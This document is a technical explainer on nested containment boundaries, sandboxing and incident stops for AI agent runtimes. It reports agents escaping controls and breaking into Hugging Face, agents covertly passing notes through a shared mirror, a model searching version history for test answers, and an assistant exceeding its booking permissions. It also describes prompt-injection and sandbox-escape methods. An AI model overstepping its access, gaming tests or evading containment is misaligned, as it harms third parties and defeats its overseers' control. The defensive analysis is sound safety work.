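# Nested containment boundaries for AI agent runtimes and the external incident stop

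## What an agent runtime is and what containment must prevent

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing actions, such as commands or tool calls, for software to carry out. The agent runtime is that software plus the processes, machines and services where the actions take effect. Containment means limiting what those actions can reach. It matters because nobody checks most of an agent's steps as they happen. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six government cyber security agencies, describes systems that operate without continuous human intervention and can sometimes create other agents to handle parts of a task.

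Containment practice is uneven. Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, examined 70 public agent projects and found that intermediate isolation was common but high-assurance audit was rare. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 68 users of AI coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal and university networks and treats the figure as anecdotal.

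### The path of one action

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a broken program, and the repair requires a software package that the machine lacks and the model cannot install itself. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains how OpenAI's hosted service handles such a step. The service sends the model the user's request, the conversation so far and the instructions for the available tools. The model returns text, which may include a proposed shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The service forwards the command to an isolated environment, streams the output back and adds it to the model's next input. This loop repeats until the model gives an answer without further commands. The model can also propose several commands in a single step, which the service can run in parallel.

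The harness is the software that passes actions to tools and returns the results. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* separates the harness, the sandbox where code runs, and the session, which is an append-only log of everything that happened. Wei uses "harness" more broadly, for all the engineering around an agent apart from the model. The narrower sense is more useful for security because it lets us ask where the harness runs and whether the agent's own code can tamper with it.

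When the install command arrives, the operating system starts a process, which is a running program with its own memory. To open a file or a network connection, a process normally has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which allows or denies it. Much of containment consists of making the kernel deny more of these requests or sending the agent's requests to a different kernel.

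In many runtimes the process runs inside a container. *Security Assurance Requirements for Linux Application Container Deployments* (Chandramouli, 2017) describes the contained application as a single operating-system process, packaged with the software it needs. Kernel features called namespaces restrict the process's view of files, users, other processes and the network, while control groups limit the hardware resources it can use. But containers on the same host share its kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents in small virtual machines, points out that a kernel bug affecting one container therefore affects all of them.

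A virtual machine has its own kernel. A microVM is a lightweight virtual machine that runs a stripped-down kernel for one workload. According to Prasakis, an agent that took over that kernel would still have to break out of the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the virtual machine on the physical host.

The package is stored outside the environment, so the request has to leave it. Traffic leaving the environment is called egress. In the service that Xu and colleagues describe, all outbound requests go through a proxy, an intermediary that enforces a list of permitted destinations. For packages, the destination is often a mirror, an internal copy of a public package store. The mirror may require a credential. One definition of *credential* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, is a data structure that binds an identity to an authenticator its owner controls. In agent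 runtimes, a credential is usually an access token or a key, and any software with a copy can generally use its permissions. OpenAI's proxy therefore adds the real secret only to outgoing requests to approved destinations, and the model and container receive a placeholder. Anthropic made a similar change after an earlier design put credentials in the same container as code written by its model, Claude. An attacker who obtained those tokens could have started new, unrestricted sessions.

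The control plane, which is outside this path but governs all of it, consists of the systems that start, configure, authorise and stop workloads. According to the documentation for Kubernetes, widely used software for running containers across many machines, the control plane makes decisions for the whole cluster, such as where to schedule work, and starts new workloads when fewer are running than the configuration calls for. An agent with authority over the control plane could give itself new machines, so losing control of it is more serious than losing control of any single container.

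### Where the evaluated system ends

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" because no human had directed the agents to do it.

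According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent run had its own container, a separate mechanism controlled the network boundary, and the containers used internal mirrors instead of connecting directly to public package stores. However, many runs used the same credential for the same mirror, and the agents could write to it. In May, they began leaving notes for one another there. At that stage they didn't need a security flaw to do this, only the access OpenAI had given them to install packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned shared channel between 7 and 13 July.

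The evaluated system is the agent under test and everything it can influence, including its runtime and any service it can write to. If one agent can write to a service and a second can read what it wrote, the two are not isolated from each other, however well each is contained otherwise. If the service can also reach the internet, as OpenAI's mirror could in order to fetch packages, an agent that gains control of the service can reach the internet too. A record held on such a service is weak evidence of what the agent did, because the agent may have edited it.

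Under this definition, an agent that can send email brings every inbox it writes to into the system under test, and no laboratory can treat the world's inboxes as part of a test. That is a fair objection to the definition, but it is a stronger reason not to give a test agent email. For each service, an operator can remove the agent's write access, give each run its own copy, or accept that the service is part of the system under test and put a boundary around it as well.

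### Sources of risk

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* groups risks by their source. One source is user misuse, which can be malicious or careless and includes wanting the agent to skip an annoying check or running a destructive command without understanding it.

Model misbehaviour is harmful action that nobody asked for. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed a minor case from ABC News in which an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. Better models do not obviously reduce this risk. According to Anthropic, they make fewer plain errors but are better at finding ways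 around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

External attackers reach the agent through its tools, files or network. They may attack the runtime conventionally or use prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent will read. A poisoned description file in a code repository is enough for prompt injection, even if the tool that fetches it has passed every malware check.

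These categories overlap in practice. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a plausible request to run a prepared prompt. The prompt's steps looked routine, but one was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker was external, but the instruction came from a legitimate user and the model followed it.

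The overlap matters little when designing a boundary, because the boundary has to hold whatever the cause. Prasakis treats the reason an agent turns hostile as irrelevant and assumes that the agent has full privileges inside the sandbox. *Airlock* (2026), a proposal for hardware-backed isolation, also treats the agent as potentially malicious and puts enforcement outside the agent's runtime. The cause does matter after an incident, because retraining may correct a model's bad behavior but will not stop another employee from pasting in a prompt from a stranger.

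### Outcomes to prevent

CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, a security company's account of the seven layers of control around its own agents, gives a practical list of what counts as an escape:

- sending data, results or source code to an outside machine, or publishing them
- moving from the agent's environment to other systems on the network or beyond it
- getting out of the sandbox to operate on the host underneath
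- taking keys or other credentials for use elsewhere
- destroying files, disks or running infrastructure
- consuming money, computing power or network requests without limit

These harms need different defences. Containment has to stop theft at the first attempt, because a backup can restore a deleted directory but nothing can recall a copied one. Unbounded consumption needs a quota rather than a list of forbidden actions, because every request may be permitted and only the total does the damage.

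Whether an action is an escape also depends on the assignment. CrowdStrike runs agents that imitate attackers, and their job is to break into a designated target. The boundary has to allow attacks on that target and block attacks on everything else, which is harder than forbidding all break-ins.

### Shaping what an agent tends to do, limiting what it can do

Controls against these outcomes work in one of two ways. Behavioural controls change what a model is likely to attempt, and include training, written instructions and classifiers, which are smaller models that flag dangerous requests or actions. Environmental controls use kernels, virtual machines, file permissions and egress rules to limit what an attempt can achieve. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* places the harness with the behavioural controls. Developers build harnesses for others to modify, and NVIDIA argues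 that a layer built to be modified cannot reliably enforce rules against modifying it. NVIDIA develops OpenShell, a secure runtime that offers a competing place for those rules, but the argument does not depend on the product.

Behavioural controls can be very good, but repeated attempts make it more likely that at least one will get through. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted to the model's responses. Anthropic's automatic reviewer of coding actions catches roughly 83% of overeager ones. If misses were independent, an agent that tried ten such actions would get at least one past the reviewer about 84% of the time. That last figure is not Anthropic's, and real misses probably cluster.

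Human approval has a similar weakness. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved about 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew. Some of those approvals were surely correct, so 93% is not an error rate, but the findings suggest that a tired reviewer is a poor final safeguard.

In the phishing exercise, the user had typed the instruction, so defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only controls in the environment could have stopped the attack, with an egress rule to block the transfer and a file boundary to keep the credentials out of reach.

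Environmental controls also have limits. NVIDIA concedes that a perfectly enforced policy can still be the wrong one. The gym assistant needed access to the booking system to be useful, so isolating its machine would not have protected the other customer's place in the queue, though finer permissions inside that system might have. Preventing harm within the access an agent legitimately has still depends in large part on the agent's own tendencies.

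### Why boundaries and a stop need each other

An incident stop is the whole sequence that ends an agent's ability to act, from the stop order to confirmed inactivity. If the boundaries still allow an agent to do harm at a rate of *r* per hour, and *T* hours pass between its first harmful act and confirmed inactivity, total harm is roughly *r* × *T*. Boundaries reduce *r* from the first minute, before anyone has noticed a problem, and a stop shortens *T*.

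An incident stop alone is too slow to prevent some harms. An agent can send out a customer database in one transfer, and stopping the agent a minute later does not recover the data. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agentic processes can outpace human monitoring, and recommends isolation to limit the blast radius, meaning the damage one failure can do.

Boundaries alone do not stop an agent from trying to get past them. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and the longer an agent searches, the more likely it is to find even a small gap. Detecting the search does not help if nobody stops the run. On 27 June, before the Hugging Face break-in, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The activity continued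 until it brought down the package service on 4 July.

Ending one process or container may not stop anything, because agent runtimes are designed to recover from failure. In Anthropic's hosted service, a container that dies appears to the model as a failed tool call, and the model can retry in a new one. Kubernetes similarly replaces missing workloads. This recovery is useful in normal operation, but during an incident it can undo an operator's attempt to stop the agent. The operator therefore needs authority over the control plane as well as the container, and the agent must not have that authority. *Airlock* notes that an agent that compromises its supervisor can bypass the supervisor's policy or alter its logs, so a stop depends on at least one intact boundary between the agent and the controls that end its run.

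## How boundaries are nested and when layers fail together

Operators usually nest several boundaries around an agent runtime, so an action has to pass all of them to reach the outside. How much safety this adds depends on whether the agent can alter a boundary from within and whether a single fault can open several at once.

### The nesting rule

A boundary can hold an agent only if the agent cannot change whatever enforces it. A firewall that runs on the agent's own machine, under an account the agent controls, offers little protection because the agent can rewrite its settings. Each boundary must therefore be enforced from further out, in a domain that the code inside cannot change. The kernel can restrict a process, the host machine can restrict a virtual machine, and network equipment can restrict the host.

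Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, followed this rule in an experiment where a leak could have done real damage. They released a self-copying program, driven by a language model, on an isolated network of virtual machines. On several occasions the program rewrote its own code after a failed attempt. The researchers concluded that no protection inside a virtual machine could count as a boundary, and worked from one axiom: "containment enforcement must reside in a privilege domain the agent cannot reach." They put four layers outside the virtual machines:

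1. A traffic filter denies everything leaving a virtual machine unless a rule allows it.
2. A caching proxy stands in for the internet when software needs packages, but serves only files stored in advance.
3. A further block around the laboratory's servers closes the remaining ways out, including traffic that starts from the proxy itself.
4. A cryptographic check prevents anyone from accidentally starting the program outside the sandbox.

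Together, the proxy and the server block avoid the weakness of OpenAI's package mirror, which could reach the internet. Guan and colleagues' proxy doesn't need to fetch anything, and the server block would stop it from doing so.

All four layers run on the hypervisor host, the physical machine that runs the virtual machines, or on services that support it. The host also runs a watchdog program that restores the rules if something disrupts them. This arrangement satisfies the nesting rule because enforcement runs outside the agent's virtual machine. But an intruder with administrator rights on the host could probably switch off several layers in one session.

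An agent can also get around the rule without touching the enforcing software, by writing something that a program outside the boundary will act on. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore calls for blocking an agent's writes to configuration files wherever they are. Coding tools often read those files to decide which commands to run automatically, and those commands often run outside the sandbox. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*, a commentary by security researchers, draws on seven sandbox escapes in popular coding tools that resulted from interactions between a restricted agent and trusted software outside its sandbox. The researchers conclude that the boundary must include every system that can receive, trust or act on the agent's output.

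Enforcement also varies in strength. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a column by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, recommends a community scale that runs from 0 to 4. A control scores 1 if the contained process can ignore it, 2 if the process cannot bypass it but an operator could reconfigure it, and 3 if the kernel enforces it and nobody can reverse it once applied. The nesting rule excludes anything below 2. The step from 2 to 3 matters if an agent gets hold of an operator's account, because the agent can then loosen any control that the operator can.

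### Seven layers of three kinds

CrowdStrike counts seven layers around its own agents, only four of which are nested boundaries. The outermost is the network, an isolated segment whose firewall denies outbound traffic by default. Higher-risk work also gets its own cloud account. Within that network, each harness runs in its own virtual machine, which operators can inspect, discard or roll back. Inside the virtual machine, containers separate the agent's workload from the harness's own tools, and filters limit which system calls a process can make.

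The innermost boundary is a CrowdStrike program called ward, which confines the agent's process to named files and network destinations. A supervisor outside the sandbox applies these limits before the agent's code starts, and neither the agent nor the harness can widen them afterwards. If the configuration fails to load, ward stops rather than starting with no rules. This design is called fail-closed, meaning that a fault, a timeout or missing information blocks the action. On the scale in TechRadar, ward would score 3 because it uses one of the kernel mechanisms listed at that level.

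Two more layers are channel gates, each of which checks only one route of action. The gate for tool calls permits only named operations and inspects their arguments, so that an agent cannot point a permitted tool at a forbidden destination. The gate for shell commands can allow a command, allow and log it, ask a human, or deny it. If the human does not answer in time, the gate denies the command. CrowdStrike also puts the rules in the agent's instructions, but only so that the agent wastes fewer turns on blocked actions.

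CrowdStrike acknowledges that neither gate backs up the other, and that a route nobody anticipated would bypass both. The command gate matches known patterns, so a sufficiently novel command could evade it. The programmer Simon Willison distrusts all such pattern lists. He discusses a case in which Snowflake's Cortex agent treated one family of commands as safe to run without approval, which let an attacker's code through before Snowflake fixed the flaw.

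The seventh layer sets resource limits at every boundary on requests, parallel agents, spending, computing power and running time. These limits do not contain an agent by themselves, and CrowdStrike concedes that they cannot distinguish a busy legitimate run from a malicious one. They do cap total resource use and draw attention to an agent that keeps hitting the cap. The time limit is also a crude stop, since it ends a run even if nobody has noticed anything wrong.

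A shell command or a tool call has to get past one gate and four boundaries. If an action takes an unforeseen route, only the four boundaries apply, so no escaping action faces all seven barriers in a row. CrowdStrike adds that some layers may be inactive in a given experiment, so the real number can be lower.

The four boundaries are not fully separate, because containers and ward both run inside the virtual machine and depend on its kernel. The container filters make a flaw in that kernel harder to reach, but an agent that took over the kernel could defeat both, leaving only the virtual machine and network boundaries to contain it. CrowdStrike says ward cannot withstand a kernel exploit, and it never deploys ward alone.

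A careless human could do similar damage. CrowdStrike sends a designated operator several kinds of request, such as to relax a container's security settings, widen ward's permissions, edit the gate's policy files or raise a spending ceiling. An operator who approved these requests without checking them would weaken four of the seven layers. CrowdStrike tries to prevent this by recording who approved each request and making every approval expire by the end of the run.

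### A Kubernetes design for comparison

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) sets out a reference architecture for agents that read logs, diagnose faults and restart services in Kubernetes clusters. The design assumes that an attacker already controls every tool the agent chooses and every argument it supplies. Its seven technical layers cover identity, authorisation, execution, network, tools, data and runtime detection, and an eighth group of controls covers approvals and budgets.

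| What the control limits | CrowdStrike's agent sandbox | Kubernetes reference architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound traffic | Isolated segment, denial by default | Denial by default, with exceptions for name lookup, the tool gateway and the model |
| Machine and kernel | One virtual machine per harness, with containers inside | An added kernel layer or a lightweight virtual machine for generated code |
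| Agent's process | Named files and destinations only | Restricted sandbox settings and monitoring that can kill a process |
| Tool calls | Tool gate | Gateway that checks the tool and its arguments |
| Shell commands | Command gate | No separate gate; generated scripts run in the sandbox |
| Changes to live systems | Simulated substitutes for production systems | Permission rules and a second check in the control plane |
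| Volume and cost | Ceilings at every boundary | Rate limits, budgets and automatic cut-offs |

The designs differ most in how they handle access to live systems. CrowdStrike can keep an agent away from anything in production, but an agent that maintains a cluster has to change live systems to do its job. Podala Narasimha therefore uses more layers to control which changes the agent may make, and sorts tools into those that observe, those that propose a change for human review, and those that act directly.

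In one worked example, an attacker plants an instruction in a log telling any agent that reads it to shut down a shop's checkout service. A reader agent that cannot change anything processes the log and passes the planning agent a summary marked as quoted material. If the planning agent follows the instruction anyway, the tool gateway blocks its request. If the gateway is misconfigured, a rule in the control plane rejects the change, and the repeated refusals trigger an alert.

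This duplication is useful because the gateway and the control plane run different software. The gateway's rules can depend on who made the request and in what circumstances. The control plane has less information, but its rule still applies if an agent steals a credential and bypasses the gateway. However, both sets of rules may reflect the same people's idea of what is harmful. A restart that nobody thought to forbid will pass both checks, and Podala Narasimha concedes that a permitted action can still be unwise. The many policies can also become inconsistent with one another over time.

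The design relies on the Kubernetes control plane, the host machines' kernels, the policy software, the gateway and the identity provider. Permissions, network rules and sandbox settings are all stored in one control plane, so a stolen administrator credential could undo most of the layers. Podala Narasimha applies the nesting rule to reduce that danger. Agents cannot modify workloads in the control plane's part of the cluster or in their own part, and a separate platform team owns the settings that grant cloud permissions.

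Neither account is an independent test. Podala Narasimha reports no measured rates of attack success, only a chart that lists at least two layers against each of ten threats. The chart does not show how often those layers work. CrowdStrike describes a system in use and reports that none of its attacking agents has escaped, but does not say how many runs it made. By a common statistical rule of thumb, no escapes in *n* independent runs is compatible with a true escape rate as high as 3/*n*, so even 1,000 runs without an escape would be compatible with a rate of 0.3%.

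### The arithmetic of shared failure

CrowdStrike describes its layers as independent, each with its own way of failing. A simple calculation with hypothetical probabilities shows how much that independence matters.

Suppose each of four layers has a 0.05 probability of failing to stop an escape. If the failures are independent, all four fail with probability 0.05⁴ = 0.00000625, or once in 160,000 attempts.

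If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a single cause that opens all four, that cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The remaining failures are still independent and add about 0.000004. The chance that all four layers fail is therefore about 0.005, or once in 200 attempts, which is 800 times the first figure. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that defeats several safeguards at once.

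More generally, if *n* layers each fail with probability *p*, and a fraction *β* of those failures is shared, the chance that all of them fail is

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)ⁿ

Extra layers shrink only the second term. In the example, a fifth layer exposed to the same shared cause leaves the total at about 0.005. A fifth layer immune to that cause reduces it to about 0.00025, so adding a different kind of layer helps more than adding another of the same kind. Even if only one failure in 8,000 had the common cause, the chance of total failure would be twice what it would be if the layers failed independently.

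Layers are likely to fail together because of ordinary things they share. The same administrator account may control the firewall, the virtual machines and the containers, a single kernel may enforce two boundaries, as in CrowdStrike's virtual machines, or a shared configuration file may repeat the same mistake in every run. CrowdStrike applies a single baseline policy to all its harnesses and lets teams tighten it but not loosen it. This prevents unnoticed exceptions, but any error in the baseline spreads to every harness.

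The agent's own skill can also link the failures, even if the layers have no parts in common. Suppose nine agents in ten defeat any given layer with probability 0.01, and the tenth, more capable agent does so with probability 0.41. The average is still 0.05 per layer. But the chance that a randomly chosen agent defeats all four is about 0.0028, roughly 450 times what it would be if the failures were independent, and nearly all of it comes from the capable agent. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester at the security company Trail of Bits whose results with GPT-5.6-Cyber are consistent with this. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with hacking skills, because it exposes too many features to attack. Failure rates measured with last year's model may therefore be far too low for this year's model at every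 layer at once.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Willison describes an attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code's automatic reviewer. The reviewer let a malicious process start. In a few runs, the agent noticed and tried to end the process, but the reviewer blocked the attempt.

The more agents run, the more likely it is that at least one finds a gap. If each of 1,200 independent runs has a 0.1% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. To keep that chance below 1%, an operator would need to keep each run's chance below about one in 120,000. Greenblatt counted about 1,200 agents on the unsanctioned channel in July 2026, and those runs were not independent. When agents can exchange messages, they can all use a gap that one of them finds.

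If all 1,200 runs load the same configuration file, the probability that the file is faulty does not rise with the number of runs, but a fault exposes every run from the start. Testing a single run thoroughly therefore protects well against a faulty file but poorly against the rare lucky search.

### Whether sandboxing can be enough

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) observe that AI safety researchers have largely seen the incidents of 2026 as a crisis of alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Kapoor and Narayanan seek a middle ground between the AI safety and cybersecurity communities. Part of the disagreement is over how much a well-built sandbox could have achieved.

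In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) describes a problem that stronger sandboxes around each agent would not solve. In a passage that Willison reproduces, Green describes how agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared package cache, which changed what the recipients did. He then imagines the same behavior among people's personal assistants, with email, Slack or shared documents in place of the cache. This would combine the two parts of a computer worm, a message that hijacks an agent and an agent that carries the message to the next one. According to Green, OpenAI researchers have shown that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, though none had turned up outside research at the end of September 2026.

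Such a message can spread without any layer failing, because it travels by a route that every boundary permits so that the agent can do its work. The agents as a group could therefore be out of control even if every sandbox worked as designed. Multiplying the layers' small failure probabilities does not give the risk of this, and adding a virtual machine around each agent would not reduce it.

The best reply is that the failed sandboxes were weak. Security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison also quotes, believes an open model from 2025 with suitable tools could have made the same kind of escape from most networks. On that view, people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. Coder's chief executive likewise argues in TechRadar that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome. Coder is a vendor and has an interest in saying so,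 but the point holds for the shared cache, because an evaluation doesn't need a cache that every run can write to.

The Trail of Bits result suggests that configuring ordinary parts better has limits, but the parts themselves can also improve. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens calls for stronger sandbox mechanisms and recalls that as recently as 2025 some people dismissed such work as a guard against science fiction. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), which Mickens directs, describes one proposal, Guillotine, which would run a powerful model under a special hypervisor, with hardware enforcement, no network connection and fail-safes modelled on the containment structures of nuclear power plants.

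A sandbox doesn't have to be perfect to be worth having. Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. In May 2026 the company reported that its staff routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright a year earlier. Anything that limits the damage becomes more valuable as this kind of access grows, even if it sometimes fails.

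The reply largely succeeds for a closed test, because the operator can remove the shared channel, supply packages from a fixed store and accept the loss of convenience. It is much weaker for the personal assistants in Green's example, because an email assistant can't work without email and a machine with no network connection is no use to its owner.

For those agents, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) adds limits on authority, meaning what an agent may do with the resources its sandbox lets it reach. CoSAI wants that authority to narrow each time one agent delegates to another. The gym assistant lacked only limits on authority. Narrow authority would also keep a hijacked email assistant from making payments or deleting files, but not from forwarding the message that hijacked it, since sending messages is its job. Operators therefore also need to detect the spread and be able to halt many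 agents together, because an agent restarted alone may find the same message in its inbox.

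## Isolating the process, the kernel and the machine

An operator can isolate an agent with rules on a single process, with a separate machine, or with something in between. The closer the arrangement is to a separate machine, the less the agent generally shares with its surroundings, and the more start-up time, memory and administration the arrangement requires. Every boundary depends on some component whose failure would allow the agent to get past it.

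### Rules on a single process

Linux has two kernel-enforced mechanisms that can confine a program without requiring administrator rights. Landlock limits which files a process may read or write and which network ports it may connect to. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a process sends to the kernel, to block access to parts of the kernel the process doesn't need.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) is a sandbox for agents built from these mechanisms. The kernel applies the rules that the operator can fix in advance, such as which folders a command may write to. A supervisor outside the sandbox decides cases that depend on what the command does as it runs, such as which address it tries to contact. Sandlock denies any operation that neither can safely decide. It also refuses to start on a kernel too old to enforce all its rules. The supervisor can also inspect the name and arguments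 of each program the agent starts, but Wang and Zheng use these only as a warning sign, because hostile code can rename a forbidden tool or write its own version.

The confined process still shares a kernel with everything else on the machine, which is often a developer's own laptop. Wang and Zheng leave kernel flaws out of their threat model, but a single serious one could defeat both Landlock and seccomp. Sandlock's memory limit is weaker than its file rules because the supervisor counts only the memory a process requests through certain system calls. Wang and Zheng consider control groups a stronger defence against a program that tries to exhaust the kernel's memory.

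In return, Sandlock adds only about 5 milliseconds to a command's start, and it did not measurably slow a Redis database. An operator can therefore confine every command separately without much delay, even though agents may run dozens of short commands a minute. At an illustrative rate of 40 commands a minute, a start-up time of 300 milliseconds would add 12 seconds of waiting each minute, while Sandlock's start-up time of 6 milliseconds would add about a quarter of a second.

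### Containers and user-space kernels

The host kernel enforces the limits of both a Landlock sandbox and a container, so adding a container around the sandbox gives little protection against a flaw in that kernel. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but hesitates to rank Seatbelt, Apple's mechanism for restricting processes on macOS, the same way. Seatbelt also relies on a shared kernel, and how it compares depends on the attacks considered.

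Careless configuration can let an agent escape a container even if the kernel has no flaw. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every task of SandboxEscapeBench, their test of deliberately weakened containers. Every task contains a known weakness, so the result does not show how the model would fare against a patched and carefully configured container. Marchand and colleagues still advise developers to treat plain Docker, the widely used container software, as insufficient by default. They also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

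A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that does a kernel's job for the container, so the agent's code rarely deals with the real kernel directly. The best-known example is Google's gVisor, which intercepts the container's system calls and answers most of them itself. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran three agents, their models and a chat server in separate gVisor sandboxes. They let one agent's container run as root, the account with full administrator privileges, because root inside gVisor has no such privileges on the host. This shows that agent software works in gVisor, but they did not try to break out of the sandboxes.

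gVisor still needs the host kernel for some operations. For that reason, *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates its isolation below that of Kata Containers, which puts each container in a small virtual machine. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) measured one effect of the sharing. The experiment ran one program for 80 minutes and started another memory-hungry program beside it every ten minutes. In ordinary containers and in gVisor, performance fell as the load grew, because the programs were competing for the same locks inside the host kernel. Programs in Firecracker, Amazon's microVM software, were unaffected. A slowdown is a long way from an escape, but two agents that can slow each other down could in principle use the delays to exchange signals.

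To defeat gVisor outright, an agent would need to exploit a flaw in gVisor or in the part of the host kernel that gVisor still uses. *Airlock* cites earlier work that found vulnerabilities in gVisor's network code.

The runtime overhead of isolation depends on the workload. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20 to 40% to the time for sequential file reads. The agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each model response, so the added delay hardly mattered. Slower file reads would probably have a noticeable effect on a coding agent that compiles a large project.

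### Virtual machines and separate hosts

The virtual machine monitor and the processor's virtualization features enforce a microVM's boundary. The guest, the system inside the virtual machine, shares only the hardware and whatever the host exposes to it. Prasakis notes that Amazon's Lambda and Fargate services run customers' code in Firecracker microVMs, as do E2B and Vercel, which host sandboxes for agents.

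Docker also gives each agent sandbox a separate kernel. The agent can use administrator commands inside the sandbox, so it can install whatever it needs. Docker relies on the hypervisor for isolation rather than on limits to the agent's privileges within the guest.

An agent could cross this boundary through a flaw in the virtual machine monitor or because the host exposes too much. A microVM has fewer features to attack than the off-the-shelf virtual machines that the Trail of Bits tester criticised. But there is little evidence about how well microVMs contain agents. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) found in June that nobody had built an equivalent of SandboxEscapeBench for gVisor, Firecracker or similar systems. The case for microVMs therefore rests mostly on their design and their long use in commercial clouds.

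An agent that took over the virtual machine monitor might reach every other guest on the same physical machine. Giving a risky agent its own host confines that damage to one workload. A separate cloud account also separates permissions, so a credential stolen in one account does not normally work in another. Anthropic runs customers' cloud sessions on infrastructure separate from its corporate, research and model-training environments, according to its *Claude Cowork architecture overview*.

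Separate hosts usually still share a network, and separate accounts share a cloud provider and often the same administrators. One administrator credential that works on both sides would undo the separation. Separation also leaves hardware idle and adds another set of permissions to maintain.

### How long each kind takes to start

Start-up time largely determines whether an operator can give each session, or even each command, a fresh sandbox. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) and *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) each propose a new isolation system and measure the start-up times of existing ones for comparison. The table lists their results alongside Wang and Zheng's approximate figures.

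| Type of isolation | Wang and Zheng | *Goldilocks Isolation* | *Shielded but Lightweight*, on Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process rules | 0.006 s (Sandlock), 0.03 s (bubblewrap) | – | – |
| Container | 0.3 s (Docker) | 0.57 s (Docker) | 1.0 s (runC) |
| User-space kernel | 0.2 s (gVisor) | 0.68 s (gVisor) | – |
| MicroVM | 0.1 s (Firecracker) | 2.4 s (Firecracker) | – |
| Container in a virtual machine | – | 1.9 s (Kata) | 6.7 s (Kata) |

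Firecracker's startup times differ by a factor of 24 between the two columns. It starts faster than Docker in one and takes four times as long in the other. The hardware differed, and the measurements probably covered different steps, since booting a bare virtual machine takes less time than also connecting its network and starting an application. Each source also has its own system to promote. Operators would do better to time their intended workload than to rely on these rankings.

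Much of the delay is avoidable. *Nanvix* (2026) measured cold starts, in which the system prepares the environment, its network devices and the application from nothing. Virtual machines that booted Linux from scratch took roughly a hundred times as long as Nanvix, a new design for running many small workloads. When the same virtual machine software instead restored a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine that had already booted, it took about as long as Nanvix. Podala Narasimha also suggests keeping a pool of sandboxes running before anyone needs them. However, idle sandboxes use memory, and every machine restored from a snapshot inherits any mistake in it.

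### Anthropic's three patterns

Anthropic uses three kinds of isolation in its products and chose among them partly based on how well the typical user can judge what the agent is about to do.

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last for one session. The code can't reach the user's computer, which limits both the damage it can do and its usefulness. Anthropic's main concern was protecting its own infrastructure and isolating customers from each other. It spent most of its review effort on the parts it had built around gVisor, because attackers had already tested gVisor for years.

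Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine. At first it asked the user's permission for every write, command and network connection. After users began approving requests without much thought, Anthropic added a process sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and write within the project folder, but by default it has no network access. Permission prompts fell by 84%. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic doubts that this kind of supervision will last as agents write more ambitious commands and work in groups.

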